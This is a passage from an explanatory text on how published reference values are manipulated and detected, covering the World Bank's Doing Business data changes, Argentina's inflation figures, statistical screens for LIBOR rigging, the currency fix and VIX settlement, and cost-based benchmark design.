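Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, left in 2018 after questioning changes to Chile's position, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* (2020). The team's staff exposed the later irregularities. In April 2020, after anonymous comments in a staff survey, the acting chief economist asked the team to report any pressure, and eight employees did so in June. The Bank announced the irregularities and paused the report in August, then published corrections in December.

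The auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had been pressured, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight of those nine said they had done it. Employees told the WilmerHale lawyers that they feared for their jobs. Some were on short contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States. Several rules were only customs, so staff had no written procedure to cite when a manager told them to depart from one.

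The technical controls were also weak. Eleven people could unlock a country's data after the draft went out, and the system neither alerted management nor recorded the unlocking. Across the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions, staff made 112 changes after circulating the drafts, and the auditors found no documented approval from the department's management for any of them. Nine of these changes, the same nine that employees reported in 2020, also lacked an adequately documented reason. Five of the nine had passed all three reviewers. The review could catch mistakes, but it did little to stop a change when the reviewers themselves were under pressure to let it through.

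### What the officials replied

Georgieva, who had become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2019, said in a statement published by the IMF (2021) that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that, in a letter to the head of the IMF board's ethics committee, she called the finding that she had played a "key role" in the changes "simply untrue". She denied that she had pressed staff to raise China's ranking because the Bank wanted more capital. According to Gulf Times, she also said that she had blocked the Hong Kong proposal and accused Kim's office of manipulation. The lawyers agree that she rejected that proposal, so the dispute is over what she asked for afterwards.

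Kim told the lawyers that his aides might have mistaken his wish to be kept informed for an instruction to improve the ranking. The lawyers found no proof that he had ordered an improper change. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition. The lawyers did not believe him, partly because he had replied to the three proposed changes with an email that said "Excellent work. Please go ahead with report publication." He said he did not remember that message. He maintained that the decision on Azerbaijan's reforms was correct, but conceded that he might have been wrong to introduce the new scoring method at once.

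Some colleagues supported Georgieva. Shanta Devarajan, who helped oversee the 2018 edition, said he never felt pressure to change China's scores and that she had told him not to compromise the report's integrity. According to a report carried by Rappler, he described some of the changes as corrections of coding errors or necessary judgements. He also complained that the lawyers had used only half of what he told them. In October 2021 the IMF's board concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role. *Statement By The IMF On Its Review* (Taktakishvili, 2021) reproduces the decision, in which the board also expressed full confidence in her.

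The board's conclusion was about one person's conduct and does not affect the Bank's corrections. The Bank's review had already found that staff made the changes outside the proper process, without new information or a basis in the published method. People still dispute who ordered the changes, and the lawyers reached their findings without a trial in which the accused could cross-examine witnesses.

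### Why the ranking ended and what replaced it

In December 2020 the World Bank (2020) said that it would publish the next edition of the ranking with corrected data. But on 16 September 2021, the day it released the lawyers' report, the World Bank (2021) discontinued the ranking, citing past reviews and audits and the need for trust in its research. Shalal reported in *External Review Finds Deeper Rot in World Bank Doing Business Rankings* that outside academics had meanwhile recommended an overhaul to limit countries' efforts to "manipulate their scores".

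Many employees also told the WilmerHale lawyers about a conflict of interest. The Bank ranked countries whose governments paid it for advice on improving their business rules, and a better place in the ranking made that advice look effective.

The successor, Business Ready (B-READY), scores a country's regulations, its public services and the experience of companies that use them. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* covers 101 economies, and the Bank planned a fuller edition for 2026. The Bank also publishes a manual of procedures and safeguards for producing the data, giving staff written rules they previously lacked.

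The scores appear by topic and by the three main areas, but politicians still want a single number. In January 2026 a Philippine official welcomed his country's rank of 53rd out of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). As long as governments compete for rank, they have a reason to put pressure on the publisher. The Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Bank, complained in *Death of Doing Business Report greatly exaggerated* (2021) that plans for a successor to Doing Business left the Bank's own governance unreformed.

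### Argentina's inflation figures

In 2007 Argentina's government intervened in the national statistics office, INDEC, and removed senior professional staff. The inflation rates INDEC published soon looked implausibly low to the public. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) reports that officials had also tried to find out which shops the office sampled. Anyone with that list could press those shops to hold down their prices while prices elsewhere rose.

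Argentina's government had a financial interest in a low inflation figure because it had issued bonds whose value rose with the official price index. Each point of inflation missing from the index reduced what it owed. A bank with a large LIBOR position had a similar motive, but it could influence the rate only through an average of submissions from a panel of banks, whereas Argentina's government controlled the office that published its index.

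The economist Alberto Cavallo built an alternative price index. His website began in 2007. It took daily prices from two large supermarkets in Buenos Aires and combined them using the methods INDEC had followed before the intervention, as *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017) explains. From 2007 to 2011, annual inflation averaged 8.5 percent in the official figures and 20.1 percent in the online index.

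Small yearly gaps compound. Over 41 months, roughly the length of Cavallo's main dataset, the two rates turn an index of 100 into

100 × 1.085^(41/12) ≈ 132 and 100 × 1.201^(41/12) ≈ 187.

If a bond's principal of 100 pesos followed the official rate, its holder would therefore be owed 132 pesos instead of 187, about 29 percent less. This is an illustration, not an estimate of investors' losses, because supermarket prices leave out rent and many services, and an investor who bought after the manipulation became known might have paid less for the bond.

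An alternative index can also be wrong, because online prices might rise faster than prices in general or one supermarket might be unusual. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, tested this by collecting prices from the largest supermarket in each of five countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online index came close to official inflation in level and main movements. In Argentina, online inflation was nearly three times the official rate. If supermarket prices generally overstated inflation, the other four countries should have shown a similar gap.

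The independence of the data mattered as much as the comparison, because INDEC did not collect the prices, choose the shops or calculate the index. Replacing its staff therefore could not affect the result. Shoppers could see the same prices on the supermarkets' websites. But the comparison could not show how the official figure had gone wrong, because false prices, altered weights and a different choice of shops could all produce the same low number.

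### How the cases compare

| Case | What changed | Who could see it | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 edition | Three data points | The ranking's staff and some senior officials | Two years and eight months |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE, 2020 edition | Data points on debts and tax compliance | The ranking's staff | About nine months |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 edition | Three reforms left out, and a scoring method | Staff saw the omissions, and other countries' scores also moved | About nine months |
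| Argentina's price index | The published rate, by steps the online index could not identify | Shoppers could suspect it, and the online index measured it | Suspicion within the first year |

The Bank corrected its figures six months after employees came forward. In Argentina, the public grew suspicious almost at once, but Cavallo dates the deception from 2007 to 2015. Proving that a figure is false does not get it corrected if the people who control the publisher want to keep it.

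### Why rules for submitters do not restrain a publisher

Rules for outside submitters work only if the publisher is honest. A trimmed mean limits the effect of an extreme submission, but a publisher can change the average after trimming. Checking that submitters had evidence for their answers would not have helped China's competitors in 2017, because the managers altered the scores after the answers arrived. A publisher may also control the records that would reveal its changes. The Bank kept backups of its final calculation spreadsheet for only 90 days, and nobody reported the China changes until long after that.

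Stricter internal approval helps only if the person approving a change is not the one demanding it. After the audit, the Bank planned to require written approval from the ranking's manager and the director above that manager, but in 2019 the pressure had come from a director.

The lawyers suggested letting outside researchers examine the data after publication. Researchers could then find errors in the calculation, but they would have needed the earlier draft to find the change to China's data, because recalculating from the altered data would also have put China 78th. The Bank planned to send late changes to everyone who had received the draft, at least two weeks before publication. This was more promising because many people would then hold a copy that the ranking's managers could not quietly edit.

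An independent measurement doesn't need the publisher's cooperation, but it is easier for some kinds of reference data than for others. Anyone can look up the price of condensed milk on a supermarket's website, but few outsiders could repeat a survey of 190 countries. If they did and scored a law on secured loans differently, the Bank could reply that experts disagree.

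## How statistical tests detected rigged rates

Regulators built their LIBOR cases on messages from the banks' files, but journalists and economists had raised the alarm years earlier using published figures. They used screens, which are statistical tests that flag data patterns consistent with manipulation. According to *Lessons from LIBOR for Detection and Deterrence of Cartel Wrongdoing* (Abrantes-Metz and Sokol, 2012), a screen needs a theory of how the cheating works and how it affects the data, a statistic that captures the effect, and comparison data that the cheating did not affect. In 1994, for example, a screen showed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Public investigations and private lawsuits followed.

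### Comparing submissions with default insurance

A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's failure to repay. If lenders think a bank has become riskier, insurance on its debt costs more, and the bank should also pay more to borrow. In a market without frictions, its borrowing rate would be close to the riskless rate plus the price of the insurance. If the riskless rate is 2.00 percent and insurance costs 0.90 percent a year, the bank should pay about 2.90 percent. If it submitted 2.60 percent for LIBOR, the gap of 30 basis points would need an explanation.

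Carrick Mollenkamp and Mark Whitehouse of the *Wall Street Journal* made this comparison for the panel banks in *Study Casts Doubt on Key Rate* (2008). The two measures had usually moved together, but from late January 2008 insurance prices rose and LIBOR did not keep up. CJR's business news digest, *Opening Bell* (2008), reported that the largest gap was 0.83 percentage points, for Citigroup. Mollenkamp and Whitehouse suggested that banks might be understating their borrowing costs to avoid looking desperate for cash, but wrote that their analysis did not prove it.

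Banks' submissions had also moved when people started watching them. Mollenkamp (2008), in *Libor Surges After Scrutiny Does, Too*, reported that dollar LIBOR made its largest jump since the start of the credit crisis on 17 April 2008, the day after his newspaper first reported doubts about the rate. He took the jump as a sign that banks might be responding to those doubts. However, a single day's jump is weak evidence because lending conditions were changing quickly that spring.

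A more general weakness of the insurance comparison is that default insurance does not cover the risk that a lender will need its cash back before the loan ends. Michaud and Upper, in *What drives interbank rates?* (2008), found no close relationship between default risk and the extra interest that banks paid, and concluded that the availability of cash mattered more for banks' daily submissions. *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies* (2020) found that default risk explained most of the jump in interbank rates around the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, but that funding costs hardly responded to insurance prices for much of the following period. An honest bank's submissions could therefore drift away from the price of insuring its debt.

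### Comparing LIBOR with other borrowing rates

Other interest rates allow a more direct comparison because they measure what someone was paying or offering for similar loans. Youle (2014), in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, compared three-month dollar LIBOR with the Eurodollar bid rate. Eurodollars are dollar deposits held outside the United States, and the bid rate is what dealers offered to pay for them. A bank asking for a loan would normally have to pay a little more than the bid. Until August 2007, banks' LIBOR submissions were 6 to 12 basis points above the bid rate. LIBOR then fell below the bid rate and stayed below it until late summer 2011, usually by 10 to 40 basis points.

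This is odd, because it implies that panel banks could borrow for less than dealers were already bidding. The gap closed soon after news that the Swiss bank UBS was cooperating with antitrust authorities, and Youle thought this resembled the breakdown of a cartel. But the crisis upset many long-standing relationships between interest rates. When few loans are made, two rates meant to measure the same market may be based on different borrowers and times of day.

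Kuo, Skeie and Vickery compared LIBOR with two further sets of rates: banks' bids for emergency loans at Federal Reserve auctions, and the rates on interbank loans that they inferred from American payment records. Youle reports that they found LIBOR submissions 10 to 30 basis points below these rates just after the failures of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, but could not distinguish LIBOR from them at other times. This fits the understatement that regulators later documented at Barclays, which submitted low rates to protect its reputation and understated them most when fear in the markets was greatest. The comparisons are too coarse to detect a change of one basis point, so they do not help identify manipulation requested by traders.

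### Submissions that were too similar

Banks can also attract suspicion by submitting rates that are too similar. If sixteen banks separately estimate their borrowing costs, their answers should differ at least slightly. *Libor Manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012) examined individual submissions for one-month dollar LIBOR between January 2007 and May 2008. The paper, which first circulated as a working paper in August 2008, split the period at 9 August 2007, when the credit crisis became apparent, and at 17 April 2008, when the press reported that LIBOR's administrator would investigate.

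Before 9 August 2007, the daily variance of the banks' submissions, which measures how widely they were spread, was not statistically different from zero. On 2 January 2007, for instance, fifteen of the sixteen banks submitted the same three-month rate, according to Youle. Abrantes-Metz and Sokol add that banks' sealed submissions moved to the same new number from one day to the next, while market measures of creditworthiness differed between banks and changed over time.

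This also has innocent explanations. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to keep its policy rate steady in the first half of 2007, and lenders regarded all the panel banks as very safe. About 65 percent of the submissions in Youle's data were whole basis points, so rounding would have hidden small differences in borrowing costs. A submitter with no recent loan could also reasonably have repeated the previous day's figure or copied the market consensus.

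The paper concluded that some individual submissions were anomalous but that the evidence was inconsistent with a material manipulation of one-month dollar LIBOR. After the Barclays settlement, Abrantes-Metz and Sokol wrote that the manipulation "in hindsight, seems rather obvious" and that a screen would probably have led to its discovery. Abrantes-Metz had run such a screen in 2008 but had not concluded that the rate itself was manipulated. The screen found anomalies worth investigating, but the figures looked much more incriminating once people knew about the emails.

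### Why a bank would stop at the cut-off

Connan Snider and Thomas Youle looked for a pattern that only a trading motive should produce. Their test relies on LIBOR's rule of discarding the four lowest and four highest submissions. Suppose fifteen banks submit 5.30, 5.31 and so on up to 5.44 percent, and the sixteenth believes it would pay 5.37 percent to borrow. Its traders hold the 10-billion-dollar, three-month contract from the earlier example, on which they gain 250,000 dollars for each basis point LIBOR falls.

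| The sixteenth bank submits | Fix | Traders' gain (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.37 | 5.3700 | 0 |
| 5.35 | 5.3675 | 62,500 |
| 5.33 | 5.3650 | 125,000 |
| 5.31 | 5.3650 | 125,000 |
| 5.25 | 5.3650 | 125,000 |

Each basis point the bank takes off its submission lowers the fix by an eighth of a basis point until the submission reaches 5.33, the fourth-lowest figure among the other banks. Below that, the procedure discards the bank's submission and averages the other bank's 5.33 instead, so the fix stops falling. A submission of 5.25 earns the traders no more than 5.33, but it is further from the truth and more likely to attract attention. A bank with a strong enough motive will therefore submit 5.33.

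Snider and Youle formalize this by giving the bank a gain of v for each unit by which the fix rises and a penalty that grows with the square of its misstatement, at a rate set by δ. If the bank's true cost is c and its submission q counts towards the average, its best choice is

q = c + v / (8δ).

The 8 appears because the fix averages eight figures. For a bank that wants a low rate, v is negative. If v / (8δ) is minus two basis points, the bank in the example submits 5.35. If it is minus six, the formula gives 5.31, but the bank submits 5.33, the lower cut-off, because going below that would not move the fix any further. Other banks that would otherwise go below the cut-off do the same, so their submissions bunch there. Banks that want a high fix bunch at the upper cut-off in the same way.

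A bank that worries only about its reputation has no reason to place itself at a cut-off. It may want to stay close to the other banks, but the public is unlikely to care whether it is exactly fourth from the bottom. Bunching at the cut-offs therefore helps separate the two motives, which comparisons with other interest rates cannot do.

### The bunching test

The test uses three-month dollar submissions from January 2005 to January 2011. For each bank on each day, Snider and Youle subtracted the fourth-lowest submission among the other fifteen banks from the bank's own submission. A result of zero means the bank's submission was at the cut-off, and a negative result means it was below.

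The researchers then had to estimate how many submissions would fall near the cut-off if all the banks were honest. They could not observe the banks' true borrowing costs, so they built a statistical model that predicted each bank's submission from the whole panel's recent submissions. In the model, similar banks' submissions can move together over long periods, but a bank's submission cannot follow whichever competitor happens to be fourth-lowest, because that competitor's rank does not affect what the bank itself pays to borrow.

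If banks pushing the rate down stop at the cut-off, fewer submissions than expected should fall just below it. Youle reports these shares for the band within one basis point below the cut-off:

| Period | Actual share | Share expected from the model |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to July 2007 | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| August 2007 to August 2008 | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| September 2008 to January 2009 | 2.3% | 4.0% |
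| February to September 2009 | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| October 2009 to January 2011 | 10.7% | 10.8% |

The shortfall was statistically significant in every period except the last, where it became significant with a narrower band of half a basis point. Many submissions that the model predicted would fall just below the cut-off fell just above it. In the early periods, almost every bank failed the test individually. Bunching weakened after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when banks probably had the strongest reputational reasons to understate their costs.

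Different groups of banks seemed to be pushing the rate in opposite directions at the same time, and the groups changed. Youle therefore saw no sign of one lasting cartel. The data looked more like separate episodes, with occasional cooperation between banks.

The test can implicate an innocent bank. If an honest bank's true cost is the fourth lowest, manipulating banks will cluster around its figure, and an outsider who sees several banks tied there cannot tell which of them moved. Youle measured how often the test makes this mistake, using simulated data in which he knew which banks were cheating. In his results table, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the test flagged a manipulating bank in 29 to 60 percent of runs and an honest one in 10 to 29 percent, depending on the assumptions. (His text gives higher detection rates for the manipulating bank.) A flag on one bank is therefore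 poor evidence that it cheated, although the pattern across the whole panel is much harder to explain without manipulation.

The test also depends heavily on the model of honest behaviour. Over 40 percent of submissions were unchanged from the day before, and most were round numbers, which can create ties without manipulation. Snider and Youle reduced this problem by comparing the data with the model's fitted submissions, which also bunch to some extent. If manipulation had affected the submissions used to build the model, the test would be less likely to detect it, because the fitted submissions would already include some of the resulting bunching.

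### Estimating the distortion

Youle also estimated how far trading motives had moved the rate between October 2005 and October 2009. He first calculated how much each bank could expect to change the fix on a given day by raising its submission slightly. This influence ranged from zero, for a bank whose submission was sure to be discarded, to an eighth of the increase. An honest bank would report the same cost however much influence it had, so he checked whether each bank's submissions shifted with its influence, after allowing for market rates, the price of insuring its debt and its usual behaviour that quarter. He then subtracted the part of each submission that varied with influence to estimate what the fix would have been without the trading motive.

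The recalculated rate was close to the published one before the crisis, but by the end of the period the published rate was almost eight basis points lower. Youle estimated the loss from a shift of that size at 455 million dollars on the 500 billion dollars of interest-rate swaps that American municipalities held.

This is compatible with the bunching test, which gave its strongest results before the crisis, because frequent manipulation need not move a rate far. Between January 2005 and July 2007, the cut-offs were on average only 3.4 basis points apart, so a bank that stopped at one of them could not have moved its quote far. In the months around the Lehman failure, the average distance was 48 basis points, which left far more room to move.

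Eight basis points is still surprisingly large. Because the fix was an average, the submissions that counted would have had to be about eight basis points too low on average, whereas Barclays' traders usually obtained changes of one or two. The estimate also depends on an assumed penalty for misreporting. Youle lacked insurance prices for five banks and treated them as honest. Barclays had the largest estimated motive, but its estimate was not statistically significant. His recalculated rate still includes any understatement meant to protect banks' reputations, so it is not an estimate of true borrowing costs.

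### Why competent analysts disagreed in 2008

The financial research firm Wrightson ICAP may have been the first to report publicly that LIBOR looked too low, in a newsletter of 3 September 2007. The firm blamed scarce lending and submissions that were slow to change, according to *LIBOR* (Hou and Skeie, 2014), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. Official institutions were also unconvinced that banks were cheating.

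Gyntelberg and Wooldridge (2008), in *Interbank rate fixings during the recent turmoil*, defended LIBOR in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Writing in their own names, they compared LIBOR with similar benchmarks before and after 9 August 2007 and found little evidence of manipulation. Dollar LIBOR had risen clearly less than its counterparts, unlike LIBOR in other currencies. A New York rate for dollar deposits went from one basis point below LIBOR to seven above it. They accepted that this was consistent with banks trying to look healthy, but many of the same banks also submitted rates for euro LIBOR, which had stayed level with EURIBOR. The New York rate was also set later in the day, after American economic news.

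They then recalculated LIBOR by bootstrapping, drawing 5,000 random samples from each day's submissions and averaging each one. The results did not differ significantly from the published rate. This shows that a few extreme figures were not distorting the rate, but the test cannot detect understatement by most of the panel, because every sample comes from the same submissions. If all sixteen banks had lowered their figures by 20 basis points, the bootstrap results would have matched the published rate just as closely.

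The BIS article also looked at trading motives. In the third quarter of 2007, commercial traders, a group that includes banks, had sold unusually large numbers of Eurodollar futures. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge argued that these traders would have profited from a low LIBOR, yet the rate rose. This argument appears to be backwards, because the futures settled at 100 minus LIBOR, so traders who had sold them gained when LIBOR rose. The futures data therefore don't rule out manipulation by the banks, but they don't prove it either, since the crisis was pushing rates up anyway.

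The IMF's October 2008 *Global Financial Stability Report* considered the question "Is the LIBOR Fix Broken?" in a box and concluded that dollar LIBOR still appeared to measure accurately what a typical creditworthy bank paid to borrow.

These analysts were often answering different questions about different months:

| Analysis | Period | Compared with | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyntelberg and Wooldridge | January 2007 to January 2008 | Similar benchmarks and resampled submissions | Little evidence of manipulation |
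| *Study Casts Doubt on Key Rate* | Gap from late January 2008 | Default-insurance prices | Submissions looked too low, without proof of lying |
| Abrantes-Metz and colleagues | January 2007 to May 2008 | Other short-term rates, insurance prices and bank values | Odd submissions, but no material manipulation of the one-month rate |
| Youle, on the bunching test | January 2005 to January 2011 | Predicted positions around the cut-offs | Widespread signs of a trading motive |

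The BIS data ended just as the gap found by the *Wall Street Journal* opened. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues asked whether the published rate was materially wrong, whereas the bunching test could detect frequent changes too small to make it so. Analysts also had no agreed measure of what banks were paying to borrow. Those who believed that insurance prices tracked borrowing costs saw the banks as hiding their weakness, while those who thought that lenders were mainly hoarding cash saw a market under strain.

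None of them had the banks' internal messages. Even in 2014, with the investigations' findings available, Hou and Skeie judged that statistical evidence of wrongdoing was still hard to pin down and that the messages had been instrumental in showing intent. Officials in 2008 correctly said that the published data also fitted innocent explanations, but they misjudged the benchmark's reliability, mainly because they took a lack of proof as reassurance.

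### Price reversals around the currency fix

The 4 pm currency fix came from real trades, so economists had no individual estimates to compare. They could instead look at how the price moved afterwards. Suppose the euro rises from 1.3000 to 1.3010 dollars just before the fix and falls back to 1.3002 a few minutes later. If the rise reflected news about the European economy, the price should have stayed up. A quick reversal suggests that heavy buying pushed the price up temporarily, at the moment when it determined what clients paid.

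Martin Evans, an economist at Georgetown University, tested for signs of rigging in *Forex Trading and the WMR Fix* (2018), using a decade of trade-by-trade data on 21 currency pairs. He compared price changes in the minutes before and after the 4 pm fix with changes at other times of day. Prices moved unusually sharply around the fix and tended to reverse direction after it. The pattern was strongest on the last trading day of the month.

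Fund managers adjust their currency holdings at the end of the month, so honest orders could explain part of the pattern. But if reversals are predictable, competing dealers should profit by selling when the price is temporarily high, which should shrink the pattern. Evans found that the reversals did not fit existing models of competitive currency trading.

Collusion could explain why competition failed to remove the pattern, but so could dealers' reluctance to take large risks within a few minutes. It also appeared in all 21 pairs throughout the decade, so it does not identify particular days or banks.

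### The settlement of the VIX

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect American share prices to fluctuate over the next 30 days. The exchange company Cboe calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price, called the strike. Traders can bet on the VIX through VIX futures and options. These contracts pay out according to a special value of the VIX, calculated from an auction of S&P 500 options on the morning the contracts expire.

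The VIX formula divides each S&P 500 option's price by the square of its strike. If strikes are evenly spaced, a one-dollar change in an option's price counts four times as much at a strike of 1,000 as at 2,000. Options with low strikes are cheap and rarely traded, so a modest order can move their prices. The formula also leaves out options with no bids, so a new bid can add an option to the index. Someone with a large position in VIX contracts could in principle lose a little on these options and gain much more when the contracts paid out.

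In *Manipulation in the VIX?* (2018), John Griffin and Amin Shams looked for trading that matched this motive. They found that trading volume in S&P 500 options jumped at the time of the settlement auction, but only in the options that entered the formula. The jump was larger for options with more influence on the result.

Honest hedging could produce a similar pattern. A trader might offset the risk of a VIX future by holding the S&P 500 options from which the index is calculated. When the future expires, the trader has to rebalance and would trade those options in proportion to their weight in the formula. Griffin and Shams tested this explanation by comparing different kinds of options, tracking how many contracts remained open around the settlement, and examining a similar volatility contract that settles differently. They judged the results consistent with manipulation but not with hedging.

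Cboe rejected the paper's conclusions, saying that they rested on a misunderstanding of VIX contracts and their settlement, and that the trading had legitimate explanations such as hedging. Investors sued the exchange, but a federal court in Chicago dismissed their claims, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Barry v. Cboe Global Markets* (2022). The case ended without a trial, so the courts did not decide whether the traders who placed the orders had manipulated the index.

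### From a suspicious pattern to a case

The LIBOR screens helped start the investigations that uncovered the messages, but they were a poor guide to who was responsible. The *Wall Street Journal* found the largest gap at Citigroup, but Barclays, whose submissions were usually among the highest on the panel, was the first bank to settle. A screen for unusually low submissions would have missed Barclays, because a bank can submit a higher rate than its competitors and still understate its own borrowing costs.

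Screens also cannot show whether a submitter believed the figure they submitted, which was the question that decided the criminal appeals. The bunching test pools many days of data, so it cannot even identify the day someone changed a figure.

How much a test can detect depends on which data are published. Snider and Youle needed each bank's submission to run their test, not just the final rate. For the currency fix and the VIX, outsiders could see trades but not who made them, so only regulators and trading venues could trace a pattern to a particular trader. Independent data for comparison matter just as much. Argentina's inflation figures could be compared with supermarket prices, but few outsiders could observe loans between banks.

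Publishing the inputs can also encourage misreporting, since banks understated their rates partly because everyone could read them the same day. LIBOR's administrator therefore began withholding individual submissions for three months in July 2013, according to Hou and Skeie. The delay gave banks less reason to hide their weakness, but it also made outside researchers wait three months to test the figures.

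## What makes a reference value costly to manipulate

Statistical screens discourage manipulation by raising the chance that someone notices it. The designer of a reference value can also discourage it by making the inputs expensive to alter or by limiting how far each alteration moves the result.

### The manipulator's calculation

A manipulator's exposure is the amount they gain for each unit by which the value moves. A trader who receives three-month LIBOR on 10 billion dollars, for example, has an exposure of 250,000 dollars per basis point. Let E be the exposure, s the shift, C(s) the cost of altering enough inputs to produce that shift, p the chance of punishment and L the loss if it comes. Manipulation pays when

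E × s > C(s) + p × L.

A LIBOR submitter could alter an input by typing a different number, so C was close to zero. If that moved the fix by an eighth of a basis point, the trader gained $31,250. Suppose the trader also faced a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The expected penalty would be $10,000, so the manipulation would still have been profitable.

A manipulator has to spend money to move a benchmark based on real trades. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2021) describes futures contracts that pay out according to an index of natural gas prices at the Houston Ship Channel in Texas. A trader who holds these contracts can push the index up by buying gas there at an inflated price. Suppose the contracts cover 10 million units of gas. The trader overpays by 10 cents on 200,000 units, losing 20,000 dollars, and the index rises by 2 cents, which brings in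 200,000 dollars. This is plausible because trades in only about 1.4 million units a week determined the real index, while the futures outstanding for many delivery months covered more than 75 million.

How the cost grows with the shift matters as well as how large it is. If the cost grows with the square of the shift, C(s) = a × s², a small enough shift costs almost nothing. Penalties aside, anyone with an exposure can then profit from some manipulation. The most profitable shift is E / (2a), so doubling the cost of altering the inputs halves the distortion but does not eliminate it. If the manipulator must also pay a fixed sum K for any shift, anyone whose exposure is below 2√(aK) loses money by trying. An expected penalty that does not depend on the size of the shift has the same effect.

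Zhang puts the fines banks have paid for manipulation at over 10 billion dollars for currency rates and over 8 billion for LIBOR and other interest-rate benchmarks. But a penalty deters traders less when they are less likely to incur it, and a careful trader can lower that likelihood by leaving no messages that prove intent. Zhang suggests that regulators ask whether the trades would have made sense for someone who held no contracts tied to the price.

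Regulators can also reduce the exposure itself by capping the size of contract positions. In Zhang's economic model, risk-averse traders bid for a good in an auction, and the auction price also settles their contracts. Each trader's manipulation adds noise to a price that affects all the others. The traders as a group can therefore end up worse off than if nobody had manipulated the price, and in some settings a cap benefits everyone.

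### Why users crowd onto one benchmark

A popular benchmark offers manipulators larger exposures, and each new user makes it more attractive to the next. Duffie and Stein identify two reasons for this. First, clients can use the benchmark to check the prices their brokers report. A client whose broker reports selling euros at 1.3500 dollars can compare that price with a fix of 1.3501, but only if the trade took place at about the time of the fix, so clients move their trades to that time. Second, busy markets are cheaper to trade in.

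A group of London banks introduced LIBOR in 1969 to attract international borrowers. It suited banks that made loans at variable rates, because LIBOR tended to rise when their own borrowing became more expensive. The derivatives traders who came later mostly wanted to bet on or protect themselves against changes in general interest rates. They had no use for the part of LIBOR that reflected the riskiness of banks. But a trader who switched alone to a more suitable rate would have found few people to trade with.

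The market that LIBOR measured did not grow to match. Duffie and Stein cite data from a unit of JP Morgan that covered 40 to 45 percent of unsecured bank borrowing, including loans from lenders other than banks. Between 2011 and early 2014, the data showed about 25 to 30 three-month transactions on a typical day, worth roughly $1 billion in total, and only a handful on the slowest days. Outstanding swaps tied to three-month dollar LIBOR had a face value of around $100 trillion, about 100,000 times a typical day's recorded borrowing. Daily trading in dollar LIBOR derivatives was about $1.15 trillion, roughly 1,000 times that borrowing.

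In the manipulator's calculation, popularity raised E but left C unchanged. The danger comes from the largest position one trader can build, so the ratio alone does not prove that manipulation pays. If 100 trillion dollars of contracts were spread among thousands of small holders, none of them would have much to gain.

Duffie and Stein therefore argue that a better formula cannot make a thin market safe for contracts on this scale, even if it uses only real loans. The administrator can make manipulation harder by counting more kinds of borrowing or by averaging over a longer period. But the broader data measure slightly different things, so the benchmark may suit its users less well.

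### Weighting transactions by size

An administrator who bases a fix on trades must also decide how much weight to give each trade. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) models this choice. The administrator sees the price and size of each trade but not who made it, and cannot punish or reward anyone. Each price is the true value plus random noise, and some traders deliberately deal at a worse price to move the fix. They know how much they stand to gain, but the administrator does not. The fix must be a weighted average of the prices, with each trade's weight depending only on its size. The administrator chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error, allowing for how traders will respond.

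In this model, large trades should count for more than small ones, even if their prices are no more accurate. For example, an oil benchmark might include nine honest trades of 1,000 barrels each at 100 dollars a barrel, and one trade in which a manipulator buys 10 barrels at 110 dollars. The manipulator's trade raises the average price to 101 dollars if all trades count equally, but only to about 100.01 dollars if they are weighted by volume.

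| Manipulator's purchase at 110 dollars | Loss on the purchase (dollars) | Fix if all trades count equally | Fix if trades count by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 barrels | 100 | 101.00 | 100.01 |
| 1,000 barrels | 10,000 | 101.00 | 101.00 |

Weighting trades by size makes the same one-dollar shift cost a hundred times as much. *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (World Economic Forum, 2014) adds that the smallest trades should have almost no weight. The weight should level off for the largest trades, because a trader with a very large contract position may be willing to lose money on a very large trade.

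Because the weight levels off for large trades, a trader could split one large trade into several that each receive nearly the full weight. If the administrator cannot detect or deter this, the best unbiased weighted average is the volume-weighted average price, in which each trade counts in proportion to its size. Splitting then achieves nothing, because ten trades of 100 barrels have the same combined weight as one of 1,000. The published version, *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021), also identifies the only weighted average that withstands a certain form of collusion among traders.

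The best benchmark in the model still allows some manipulation. If the contracts are very large compared with the underlying market, it may be impossible to remove every incentive to manipulate. Even where the administrator could remove them all, the necessary weights would use the honest prices so poorly that the benchmark would be less accurate overall. Duffie and Dworczak considered only weights based on transaction size, which excludes medians and trimmed means because they discard prices by rank.

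### Mean, median or trimmed mean

*From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2026) compares formulas by the minimum a manipulator must spend to move the result by a chosen amount. Altering a price costs a fixed sum plus a variable sum that grows with the size of the change. On a blockchain, for example, an attacker may have to pay a fixed sum to have a transaction of any size processed at the right moment. The comparison covers every formula that returns the midpoint when prices are spread symmetrically around it, including the mean, the median and the trimmed mean.

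Suppose eleven sources all report 100, a manipulator wants the result to be 101, and altering a source costs a flat F, however large the change. If the result is the mean, the manipulator can spend F to raise one source by 11, which brings the total from 1,100 to 1,111. The median is the sixth of the eleven figures in order of size, so moving it to 101 requires raising six sources, at a cost of 6F.

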